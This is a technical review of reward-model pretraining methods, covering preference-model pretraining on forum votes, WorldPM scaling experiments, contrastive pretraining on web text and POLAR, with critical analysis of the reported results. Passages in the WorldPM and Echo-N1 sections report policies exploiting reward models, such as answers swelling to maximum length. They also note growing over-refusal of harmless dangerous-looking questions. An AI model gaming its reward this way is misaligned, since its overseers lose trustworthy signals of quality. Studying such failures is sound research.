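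Pretraining on the preference loss alone helped when there were very few fine-tuning pairs, but as the number grew, the model did worse over most of the range than one that had skipped preference pretraining. Only the two losses together gave a consistent improvement. The same pattern held with the other pretraining and fine-tuning sets.

They hypothesize that the preference loss alone encourages shortcuts. A pair of Reddit threads shows only which one got more votes. If longer comments tend to get more votes, the network can lower its loss by measuring length or counting certain common words, which is of little use for judging summaries. The next-token loss provides a target at every word of the better text, so the network has to keep the features it needs to model language. Training on votes alone may also erode useful features from the original pretraining. The comparison doesn't distinguish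 between these explanations, since a next-token loss would help in either case.

The finding has held up in a different domain. *CodePMP* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) pretrained reward models on pairs of programs, in which a stronger language model wrote the preferred program and a weaker one wrote the other. The reward models were then fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems and used to pick the best of 64 solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the chosen solution was correct 35.8% of the time after pretraining with the preference loss alone, 37.6% with the language-modelling loss alone and 42.4% with both. On easier school problems, the preference loss alone did better than the language-modelling loss alone and the combination was again the best, but the differences were at most two points. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) applies the idea to ordinary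 reward-model training, citing the Anthropic result when it adds a next-token loss on the preferred answer.

### Replacing the worse text with model-written text

Relying on votes limits PMP to sites that have them. Askell and colleagues therefore tried a version in which a language model writes the worse text. They fine-tuned a model of about three billion parameters to imitate the better Reddit texts, then replaced the worse text in every pair with a sample from this model. A developer could do the same with any collection of good human writing, even without votes.

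Pretraining on these pairs transferred significantly better to HellaSwag than pretraining on the original Reddit pairs, and somewhat better to Learn to Summarize. Results on the Ethics sets were mixed. The team attributes this pattern to the network learning to recognise machine-written text. A model wrote all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries in Learn to Summarize, while the Ethics sets contain no model-written text.

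If this explanation is right, the improvement is little evidence of how well the method would work for a reward model in RLHF. A reward model usually compares two answers from the same policy, so it can't tell them apart by whether a machine wrote them. Recognising machine text might still help if it generalises to noticing the errors that make such text recognisable, such as contradictions. But it could equally lead the reward model to reward answers that merely sound human.

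The program pairs that Yu and colleagues used avoid this problem, because models wrote both programs in each pair and the difference between them is competence. The preferred and rejected programs also had similar average lengths, which removes length as a shortcut for telling them apart.

### Training an assistant

Anthropic used the recipe the following year to train a conversational assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, that gave two replies at each turn. The workers picked the more helpful reply in one task, and in the other they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

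The comparisons, about 162,000 in total, came from three rounds of collection. The first produced 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. In the second, an early preference model selected the replies that workers saw, usually from 16 candidates, which added 52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmfulness. In the third, workers chatted with policies already trained with reinforcement learning, which the team updated about once a week. This round added 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness.

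Every preference model in the study, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, went through language-model pretraining, PMP on the three public sources, and then one pass over the human comparisons. The policy started from a language model without PMP, which the team had trained to behave as if a long prompt of exemplary conversations preceded every chat. PMP therefore affected the policy only through the reward, which was the preference model's score minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary, so the policy's training depended almost entirely on the preference model's score. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time.

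The study used PMP in a working RLHF system but doesn't show how much PMP contributed, because every preference model went through that stage. The effect may have been small at this scale, because the gain in the 2021 experiments was already shrinking between 500 and 5,000 pairs, and the assistant had more than 150,000.

Even a small gain in accuracy could be worth a lot of labels, though. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of their helpfulness models:

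$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{8\times 10^{4}}$$

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the comparisons adds about 1 point. At that rate, a pretraining stage that added 2 points would help as much as quadrupling the number of human-labeled comparisons, for example from 40,000 to 160,000.

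The shared pretraining also limits what one of the paper's safety checks can detect. The team split the comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained a policy against one model while the other evaluated it independently. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the score from the model used for training rose above the other. This gap reveals errors specific to one half of the labels. However, both preference models had been through PMP, so a bias that each had learned from forum votes, such as a preference for confident answers, would raise both scores without creating a gap. Bai and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that the two models may fail in correlated ways.

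### Public evidence of later use

In Anthropic's next large study, *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model instead of people judged which of two replies was less harmful, following written principles. People continued to judge helpfulness. The preference model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons. The paper describes the rest of the pipeline, including preference-model training, as exactly the same as in RLHF, which suggests that Anthropic still used PMP. The glossary of a later Anthropic paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), defines a preference model as a pretrained language model fine-tuned on comparison data and doesn't mention a stage in between. Anthropic may have dropped PMP by then, or the glossary may just leave it out for brevity.

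Two Chinese developers have described using PMP by name. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), from Alibaba, reports pretraining a reward model on a "vast" set of comparisons, which it doesn't identify, and then fine-tuning it on better-quality human judgements of Qwen's own answers. It gives the percentage of pairs that the model ranked correctly after each stage:

| Test set | After PMP | After fine-tuning |
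|---|---|---|
| Qwen helpfulness, answers before RLHF | 62.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen helpfulness, including answers after RLHF | 61.6 | 69.7 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, base | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| Stanford SHP | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| OpenAI PRM800K | 70.6 | 70.5 |

Fine-tuning added 12 and 8 points on Qwen's own data and almost nothing elsewhere, and it lowered the score on one of Anthropic's sets by 2.5 points. The model therefore had most of its general ability to rank answers before it was trained on the new human labels, which were necessary mainly for judging Qwen's own output.

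The report attributes the scores on other developers' data to good generalisation. But the 76.5% on Anthropic's base set is suspiciously high. Bai and colleagues reported 74% for their own final preference model on their base test set, although the two test sets may not be identical. Qwen's pretraining comparisons may have included Anthropic's public training data, which could explain the high score. The table also has no row for a reward model that skipped PMP, so it gives no estimate of how many labels PMP saved.

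The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes the same two stages for a model from 01.AI. The model ranked sixth in October 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between models. The pretraining pairs came from public preference datasets. The developers trained a separate reward model on each dataset and kept only the datasets whose reward models did well on internal tests. In the second stage, annotators rated answers on several criteria, such as correctness and code style, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. The report's account of reward modelling includes no comparison with a version trained on the second stage alone.

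For Yi-Lightning, preference model pretraining means training first on a large collection of other people's preference data, instead of forum votes, and then on a smaller set of the developer's own. The developer pays for fewer new labels, but someone had to produce the public datasets for this purpose, unlike the votes on Stack Exchange.

Mathematics tests by Yu and colleagues give a reason to look beyond forums. Reward models pretrained on program pairs chose correct solutions more often than models pretrained on web pairs from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, and the gap widened as the number of candidate solutions grew. They also report that a model with their pretraining and 500 fine-tuning samples performed as well as one with 40,000 samples and no such pretraining. This advantage shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows, and it concerns correct reasoning rather than people's preferences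 between answers.

Researchers still use forum data. The experiments in *WorldPM* (2025) include preference models trained on pairs from Stack Exchange and from Quora, another question-and-answer site.

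## Forum votes at larger scale

The 2021 experiments used forum votes to prepare a network for fine-tuning, but left open whether a preference model keeps improving as the number of votes grows. To find out, Alibaba's Qwen team and researchers at Fudan University trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs in *WorldPM* (World Preference Modeling). They were looking for a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of training and the test loss. In language modelling this relation is a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the loss by about the same percentage.

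### Choosing the forum

The team first took 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora and trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each set. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly:

| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Objective tests | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
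| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| ArmoRM, an existing reward model | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 |

Stack Exchange data gave the best results of the three forums on every test and needed the least cleaning. When the team removed pairs whose votes conflicted with the scores of another Qwen reward model, the RewardBench score rose from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for Stack Exchange. The team attributes this to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control, and used its pairs unfiltered for the main runs.

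An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted it. Two answers to the same question can form a pair whenever their scores differ. This is looser than the 2021 rule, which used logarithms to ignore small differences in votes. To check whether close votes are too noisy, the team trained separate models on pairs with small and large gaps. Most results were similar, but training on pairs that differed by only one or two votes gave 79.9% on RewardBench, compared with 84% to 86% for wider gaps.

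The main runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Each model made one pass over the pairs, about 30 billion tokens, in batches of roughly 10,000 pairs. *WorldPM* uses only the Bradley–Terry loss, dropping the next-token loss of the 2021 recipe and, judging by its stated loss, the binarisation as well. It doesn't compare the two recipes, so it's unclear whether the larger networks made the next-token loss and binarisation unnecessary or whether keeping them would have improved the results.

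The team recommends large batches because they gave better results in a test with a fixed number of training steps, but the runs with the largest batches also trained on 16 times as much data as those with the smallest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* provides cleaner evidence, since using the large batch and the constant learning rate gave the same final performance with about 35% less computation.

### Where the loss falls

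The team sorted its tests into three main classes. In the first, one answer is deliberately flawed: it contains an inserted factual error, or it is well written but incomplete or off the topic. The objective tests have a correct answer, in mathematics, programming, science or following exact instructions. The subjective tests use judgements from visitors to Chatbot Arena, from the trained annotators of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, and from GPT-4. As training data increased, the test loss changed as follows:

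| Class of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately flawed answers | falls | falls | falls |
| Objective knowledge | no improvement | falls slightly on some tests, rises on harder ones | falls on all six tests |
| Subjective taste | levels off or rises | levels off or rises | levels off or rises |

For flawed answers, the loss followed a power law at every model size. This suggests that some of the weaknesses a policy can exploit in a reward model come from too little training data. The team calls the objective results emergent, meaning the ability appears only in larger models. They tested only three model sizes, so they can't say where between 7 and 72 billion parameters it appears, or whether it appears suddenly.

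On the subjective tests, the smallest model was clearly worse than the others, but the 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. This is the most important result for anyone hoping to replace human labels because, as the team points out, developers can now check much of mathematics and code automatically, so they depend on reward models mainly for questions of taste.

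### Length and style

Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the documentation page for the largest model, explains the flat results as an average. A person choosing between two answers weighs usefulness, tone, length and more, and training may improve the model's agreement with people on some of these while reducing it on others. Style is the part that the team could measure. They corrected for it by combining the reward model's score difference with the style difference between answers A and B:

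$$R = \alpha\,(r_A-r_B)+\beta\cdot Z$$

Z contains four numbers, one each for length, lists, headers and bold type. Each is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. If A has 300 tokens and B has 200, the length entry is 100/500, or 0.2, before a final normalisation. The team then chose the weights α and β that best predicted the raters' picks on each test. Style therefore improves each reward model's predictions as much as it can on that test, so the remaining differences between models must come from something else.

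The correction barely changed the results for HelpSteer2's trained annotators, but it changed them considerably for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4. It also mattered more for larger models and longer training, because these models relied less on style and so lost more where raters rewarded it. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the two human-labelled tests but remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels.

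Style therefore explains much of why larger models didn't seem to help, but not why more data didn't help. Even the corrected loss failed to improve with training, and the team leaves the reason as an open question. Overconfidence can't fully explain this either. As a model's score differences grow, each disagreement with a rater adds more to the loss, even if the model's rankings are no worse, but fitting α would shrink those differences again.

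The votes weakly favour longer answers, and early in training the model exaggerated this preference. It ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had more votes, but only 57% when the shorter one did. The first figure then stayed about level while the second rose slowly, so much of the later training went into learning the pairs where the shorter answer had more votes. Askell and colleagues suspected this kind of shortcut, but in *WorldPM* more data weakened it without a next-token loss.

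Best-of-N sampling showed the same conflict over length. The team generated 256 answers to each prompt and used versions of WorldPM from different stages of training to select the best one. Later versions selected shorter answers. On Arena Hard, whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge is only asked for the best answer from a human perspective, results with the 72-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.6 million pairs. The amount of vote data that looks best therefore depends heavily on the judge's instructions.

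### Fine-tuning with and without WorldPM

To measure how much WorldPM helps later training, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on three preference datasets, starting either from the ordinary network or from WorldPM. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy, corrected for style, first without WorldPM and then with it. The last two columns average the published scores over five objective tests and over three tests with flawed answers.

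| Fine-tuning set | Pairs | Chatbot Arena votes | Objective tests | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.5 → 70.8 | 83.0 → 86.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.0 → 71.6 | 84.0 → 83.5 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1 → 68.9 | 73.5 → 74.8 | 85.9 → 85.5 |

As in 2021, the gains are largest for the smallest dataset. They are also largest on objective tests. *WorldPM* reports relative gains, which look bigger than the same gains in percentage points. The largest for this model is 14% on a programming test, where the score rose from 60.8% to 69.3%, or 8.6 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain on objective tests was only about one point with each dataset.

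With WorldPM, 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs gave better results in all three columns than 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs did without it. The two datasets differ in quality as well as size, so this comparison doesn't establish a 14-fold reduction in the labels needed. On Chatbot Arena votes, the baseline without WorldPM also gained only 0.4 points from using the larger dataset instead of the smaller one. A proper estimate would require fine-tuning on different amounts of the same dataset.

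The labels are also not all human, although the team describes all three datasets as human preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites UltraFeedback and the work behind RLHFlow as examples of preference data labelled by language models. Only HelpSteer2 clearly has human labels. Several annotators rated each of its answers, so the 7,000 pairs took many more than 7,000 judgements.

WorldPM slightly lowered the scores in the last column with the two larger datasets. It had scored around 90% on two of the three flawed-answer tests before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning apparently erased some of what the model had learned from the votes. The baseline skipped the extra training stage, so some of the gains may come from the additional training rather than the votes. The 2021 control for this used a different forum and older models.

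The team also tested the effect on a policy, which Askell and colleagues had left to later work. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Qwen's own preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. WorldPM improved the policy's score on every test:

| Test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
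| Code | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| Instruction following | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| Arena Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Alpaca Eval | 90.9 | 91.0 |

The gain in creative writing is encouraging because judging creative writing is a matter of taste. The first five tests are Qwen's own and follow Arena Hard's method of AI judging, so their judge may score concise answers higher, as WorldPM does. The paper doesn't give the size of the in-house dataset, so the gains can't be expressed as a number of labels saved.

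### Whose preference the votes record

The Qwen team describes WorldPM as a "unified representation of human preferences". Its best evidence is that the topic of the training data hardly affects the results. Models trained only on Stack Exchange's programming questions, only on mathematics or only on its other 170 or so sections agreed with Chatbot Arena voters at rates within a point of each other. But these sections have similar rules and voting habits, and most of the site's content concerns programming and mathematics. Votes from Reddit and Quora transferred less well, so the experiment shows a preference shared across Stack Exchange rather than by people in general.

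Votes also depend on things other than quality. Most answers on Stack Exchange have fewer than ten upvotes, so a few readers can decide which answer counts as better. An early answer has more time to collect votes, and the pair rule doesn't correct for this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses a training dataset of Reddit stories in which pairs are filtered by posting time, as well as by length and vote margin.

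Voters on a programming site also have little occasion to judge whether an answer is dangerous. In the safety tests, WorldPM learned to recognise harmful answers, but later in training its loss rose on harmless questions that look dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a game. The team describes this as the model becoming more conservative. Fine-tuning from WorldPM gave the 72-billion-parameter model no consistent gain in safety.

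The team argues that votes which seem wrong are genuine preferences rather than noise. They collected Stack Exchange pairs where another reward model preferred the answer with fewer votes, and trained a model only on the votes in these pairs. When trained on the pairs with the strongest disagreement, the new model scored 15.8% on RewardBench. Reversing its choices would give 84.2%, about as good as training on pairs where the votes and the reward model agreed. They take this as a sign that the disputed votes follow a pattern of their own.

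But the experiment can't show whether the voters had a different taste or made mistakes. The selection keeps exactly the pairs whose labels contradict the other reward model, so a network trained on them learns to reverse that model's rankings in either case.

### Later use

Qwen released WorldPM-72B along with versions fine-tuned on each of the three datasets, and recommends further fine-tuning for specific tasks. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), the paper that introduced POLAR, uses the UltraFeedback version as a baseline.

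An outside team had mixed results with the model. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned WorldPM-72B to judge empathy in conversations with an AI companion. It ranked 98% of their test pairs correctly, and 78% of pairs with answers from an unfamiliar model. Their own 32-billion-parameter judge, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, scored 93% and 69%. But when they used WorldPM as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy's answers grew to the maximum allowed length within a few steps, which didn't happen with their own judge. Scoring each answer against a fixed reference answer only delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to 4,000.

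Zhang and colleagues attribute the length bias to their fine-tuning data, in which the preferred answers were usually longer. They didn't fine-tune an ordinary 72-billion-parameter network on the same data, so their results don't show whether WorldPM reduced or increased the bias. Training on millions of votes had made the model rely less on length, but it learned to do so again from a small, skewed dataset.

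Nobody appears to have replicated the scaling curves in 2026. The closest work is by Raychev and colleagues, who trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories and found that it matched 79% of held-out votes. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, which they then used to train policies that write stories. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy, so in this case size did help on a question of taste. But the 32-billion-parameter judge also graded the policies, so the improvement is measured by a model of Reddit votes, and people might not prefer the resulting stories.

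*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs from public preference datasets failed to improve on the initial reward model, while curated pairs kept helping. Its developers see this as partly consistent with WorldPM's flat results on subjective tests, but their average also includes objective tests, where WorldPM did improve with more data. The difference may arise because language models labelled much of the public preference data, while people cast the Stack Exchange votes.

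## Contrastive pretraining of reward models on unlabelled text

Forum votes are free for the developer, but people still had to read the answers and vote. A contrastive objective needs no human judgments, because the developer builds each comparison so that the right answer is already known. The right answer can be the true ending of a web page, a text written by the same language model as a reference text, or the original of an image caption in which a script changed one word. The reward model then learns whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which may have little to do with what people prefer.

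### Matching the two parts of a web page

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models on mathematical web pages. They joined the pages into one stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk, the prefix, serve as the prompt, and the other 1,024, the suffix, serve as the answer. For each prefix, the true suffix is the preferred answer, and the other suffixes in the batch are the rejected ones.

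Suppose a batch has three chunks, about the height of a room, a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and the odds in a dice game. The reward model scores every prefix with every suffix:

| Prefix | Room suffix | Proof suffix | Dice suffix | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Proof | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Dice | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the B − 1 wrong suffixes in each row and then over the B rows:

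$$L_{\text{BT}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i} -\log\sigma(s_{ii}-s_{ij})$$

In the room row, the true suffix outscores the others by 1.3 and 1.0, which gives losses of 0.24 and 0.31. The dice row has the highest loss because the room's suffix scores 0.4 more than the true one. Averaging the losses over all pairs gives a batch loss of 0.40. InfoNCE would instead put all the scores in a row into a single fraction. The pairwise loss is the one developers use for human labels, so they could fine-tune the same head on those labels afterwards.

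The method takes more compute than it seems to. In the earlier example with robot recordings, the encoder processed each piece once, and the table was filled in with dot products, which take little compute. A reward model processes the prefix and suffix together, so every cell of the table needs its own pass through the network, and a batch of 32 chunks needs 1,024 passes. The training sets on Hugging Face's *reward-scaling* page have about 7,000 chunks each, or 11 million tokens. At a batch size of 32, one run therefore makes only about 220 updates but processes roughly 350 million tokens.

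### Score centring

Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, nothing stops the scores from drifting. Fan and colleagues add a penalty on their size:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + c\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\Big[s_{ii}^2+\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}^2\Big]$$

With their setting of c = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.014 to the loss for the table above, but would add 2.25 if every score were 10 higher. It also discourages large gaps between scores, which is useful because the labels are noisy. For example, the true continuation of a web page may be a list of links.

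Fan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with and without centring and used each version for best-of-N sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With centring, the best accuracy was 5.4 points higher than with an untrained reward head. Without it, the gain was 2.8 points, and accuracy peaked at a small N, then fell below that of a random choice as N grew. They suspect that centring prevents a few answers from getting undeservedly high scores. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt can't change which answer wins, so centring must have changed the ranking of the answers and not only the scale.

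### Gains over an untrained head

The headline result is a gain of up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, and up to 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. Both numbers compare the best checkpoint of a run with the same network under a random, untrained head. Most questions in RewardBench 2 offer four answers, so guessing scores about 25%, and five untrained heads averaged about 26%. The absolute scores are much less impressive:

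| Starting network | RewardBench 1 | RewardBench 2 | Best similar-sized model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 60.0 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 65.6 | 36.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3 billion | 70.0 | 46.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7 billion | 73.8 | 57.0 | 68.8 |

Fan and colleagues report that all four models rank in the top ten for their size on RewardBench 2, but the smallest model's size group has only four members and the next has twelve. The Qwen networks also started from higher scores because they had already been through instruction tuning, which normally uses human-written answers and preference labels. The Qwen results therefore don't show what a network can learn without human supervision.

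Reporting peak scores creates another problem, because different skills may peak at different times. In one run, the mathematics score rose by as much as 9.6 points, while the overall score never rose by more than 1.0. Picking the best checkpoint also requires the benchmark's labels, so a developer without them wouldn't know when to stop training.

### Batch size and sentence splitting

Fan and colleagues varied the recipe on the three-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives peak gains in points on RewardBench 2:

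| Version | Mathematics | Safety | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 8 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Batch of 16 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Batch of 32 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Batch of 32, cuts only between sentences | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Batch of 32, a different set of mathematical pages | 14.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

A batch of 32 gives each prefix 31 wrong suffixes, compared with 7 in a batch of 8. It also takes four times as much computation for the same text, and the team didn't test whether a batch of 8 would perform as well given the same amount of computation.

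Surprisingly, cutting only between sentences removed almost all of the gain. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the mix of chunks in each batch. Their method for keeping sentences whole discards many passages, so the remaining chunks come from unrelated pages and the model can reject a wrong suffix by its topic. With cuts anywhere, many chunks in a batch are neighbours from the same page, and the model has to identify which text follows which. This explanation is plausible, but cutting mid-sentence also gives the model a broken sentence to complete, which could account for the gain instead. Using neighbouring chunks cut only between sentences would distinguish between the two explanations.

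### What matching can teach

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers later worked out what the ideal contrastive score means for a reward model. The paper studies image captions, but the mathematics also applies to text. If the wrong suffixes are independent of the prefix, the ideal score depends on how much more often a suffix occurs after this prefix than in general. A suffix that gives the height as 16 feet is far more common after this room problem than elsewhere, so it gets a high score. But if clear writing is equally common after every prefix, it doesn't affect the score. The objective should therefore teach a model whether an answer fits its question, but little about qualities that are good in any answer. This fits the large gains in mathematics, although those could also come from the training text being mathematical.

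### Using the web-trained reward model

For best-of-N sampling, Fan and colleagues drew up to 32 answers from policies with one to eight billion parameters. When they used the seven-billion-parameter reward model to select an answer, results usually improved as N grew on mathematics, instruction following and detecting hateful statements. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, trained on 26 million curated pairs, did better in most settings, but their lead narrowed with stronger policies.

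The team also used the reward model to train two Llama policies with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of test problems each policy solved:

| Reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Head trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
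| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion parameters | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |

The web-trained head beat the random one in every column, but by only 0.7 to 2.1 points. On MATH, the smaller policy improved by 15.2 points with the web-trained head and by 13.1 with the random one, so most of that gain did not come from the web text. Fan and colleagues don't explain why a random head helps so much. Each figure is the best test-set score from five epochs. Choosing the best epoch this way would raise all the figures somewhat, but probably not by 13 points.

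They never fine-tuned these reward models on human labels, but suggest doing so in future work. Their experiments therefore show that raw text contains some of the information in human labels, but not how many labels it could replace.

### Telling policies apart

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* presents POLAR, a method from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University that trains a reward model to tell whether the same language model wrote two texts. The method also includes a stage with human labels.

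The motivation comes from the usual objective in reinforcement learning, the reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the initial policy. For a prompt x and an answer τ, the policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^\star(\tau\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{init}}(\tau\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,\tau)/\beta}$$

The number Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

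$$r(x,\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(\tau\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Since the last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, choosing a reward amounts to choosing a target policy. Suppose β is 0.1, the target policy is four times as likely as the initial policy to produce answer A, and both are equally likely to produce answer B. Then A's reward is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, higher than B's.

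A developer usually can't compute the target policy's probabilities but may have a sample from it, such as a good reference answer. POLAR therefore replaces the ratio with a learned judgement of whether a candidate answer and a reference answer come from the same policy. This step is more an analogy than a derivation, because the ratio compares one text's probability under two policies, while POLAR scores how well two texts match.

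Each pretraining example starts with a passage of 1 to 1,024 tokens from ordinary pretraining text. One randomly chosen language model continues it twice, giving A₁ and A₂, and another model continues it once, giving B₁. The reward model takes the prompt p, a reference and a candidate, and trains on this loss:

$$L_{\text{pretrain}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,A_1,A_2)-r(p,A_1,B_1)\big)$$

By the same reasoning as for web pages, the ideal score is roughly the logarithm of how much more likely the candidate is to come from the model that wrote the reference than from another model. This score doesn't depend on quality, so if a poor model wrote the reference, another poor answer from that model should score higher than a good answer from a better model.

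The pool had 184 models, including 78 checkpoints from a single training run. These models generated 3.6 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter reward model and 0.94 trillion for the 1.8-billion-parameter one. Both reward models started from conventionally pretrained language models. The developers sampled at a temperature of 1.0 because lower temperatures made the texts too similar and higher ones distorted each model's usual behaviour.

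### From authorship to human preference

To connect the scores to quality, annotators ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer, A, became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best, B, above the worst, C:

$$L_{\text{fine-tune}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,A,B)-r(p,A,C)\big)$$

Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 66.3% to 74.0% on a test of whether it could rank the second- and third-best answers correctly when given the best one as a reference. Before fine-tuning, the model was about as accurate as a simple comparison of the answers' embeddings, which was right 65.5% of the time. Embeddings are vectors that a separate OpenAI network computes to represent meaning.

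Pretraining the larger POLAR model took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $320,000, not counting text generation. At $1 to $2 each, 150,000 human rankings would cost $150,000 to $300,000. A single developer might therefore do as well to buy twice as many rankings instead of pretraining, but one who can reuse a published POLAR model pays only for the fine-tuning.

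### What the pretraining added

The developers trained two further versions of each reward model on the same human rankings. One skipped the POLAR pretraining, and the other also scored answers without a reference, as an ordinary reward model does. They used all of them to train InternLM3-8B, a language model that averaged 56.49 over 20 benchmarks before reinforcement learning:

| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Policy score, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy score, 7B |
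|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 74.0 | 62.60 | 76.3 | 63.18 |
| Without pretraining | 72.6 | 59.45 | 76.5 | 60.76 |
| Without pretraining or references | 63.3 | 57.60 | 70.8 | 59.73 |

With the larger reward model, the policy gained 6.7 points in total, of which 3.2 came from an ordinary reward model, 1.0 from the reference answers and 2.4 from pretraining on 3.6 trillion tokens. The reference answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but pretraining lowered it by 0.2, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that pretraining didn't help.

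The two sizes of POLAR were also close in accuracy, only 2.3 points apart, but Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.7 when trained with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger one. It averaged 49.6 when trained with a 72-billion-parameter version of WorldPM.

The 2.4-point gain from pretraining was uneven across the benchmarks. Pretraining added 6.2 points on general tasks and 5.0 on instruction following, but only 1.4 on mathematics, 0.6 on coding, and 0.4 each on reasoning and knowledge. Language models grade the answers to the general tasks, and they may favour the style that POLAR teaches, since it rewards a policy for resembling reference answers from models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A comparison by human judges would show whether people also prefer the resulting answers.

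The version without pretraining also had far less training overall, and the developers didn't run the fairer baseline of next-token training on the same 3.6 trillion tokens.

The developers also did not vary the number of human rankings. They claim a large saving by comparing POLAR's 150,000 labels with about 15 million for WorldPM and 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B. But WorldPM's labels are forum votes that nobody paid for, and elsewhere in the same paper the developers say that the Skywork model used only 80,000 pairs.

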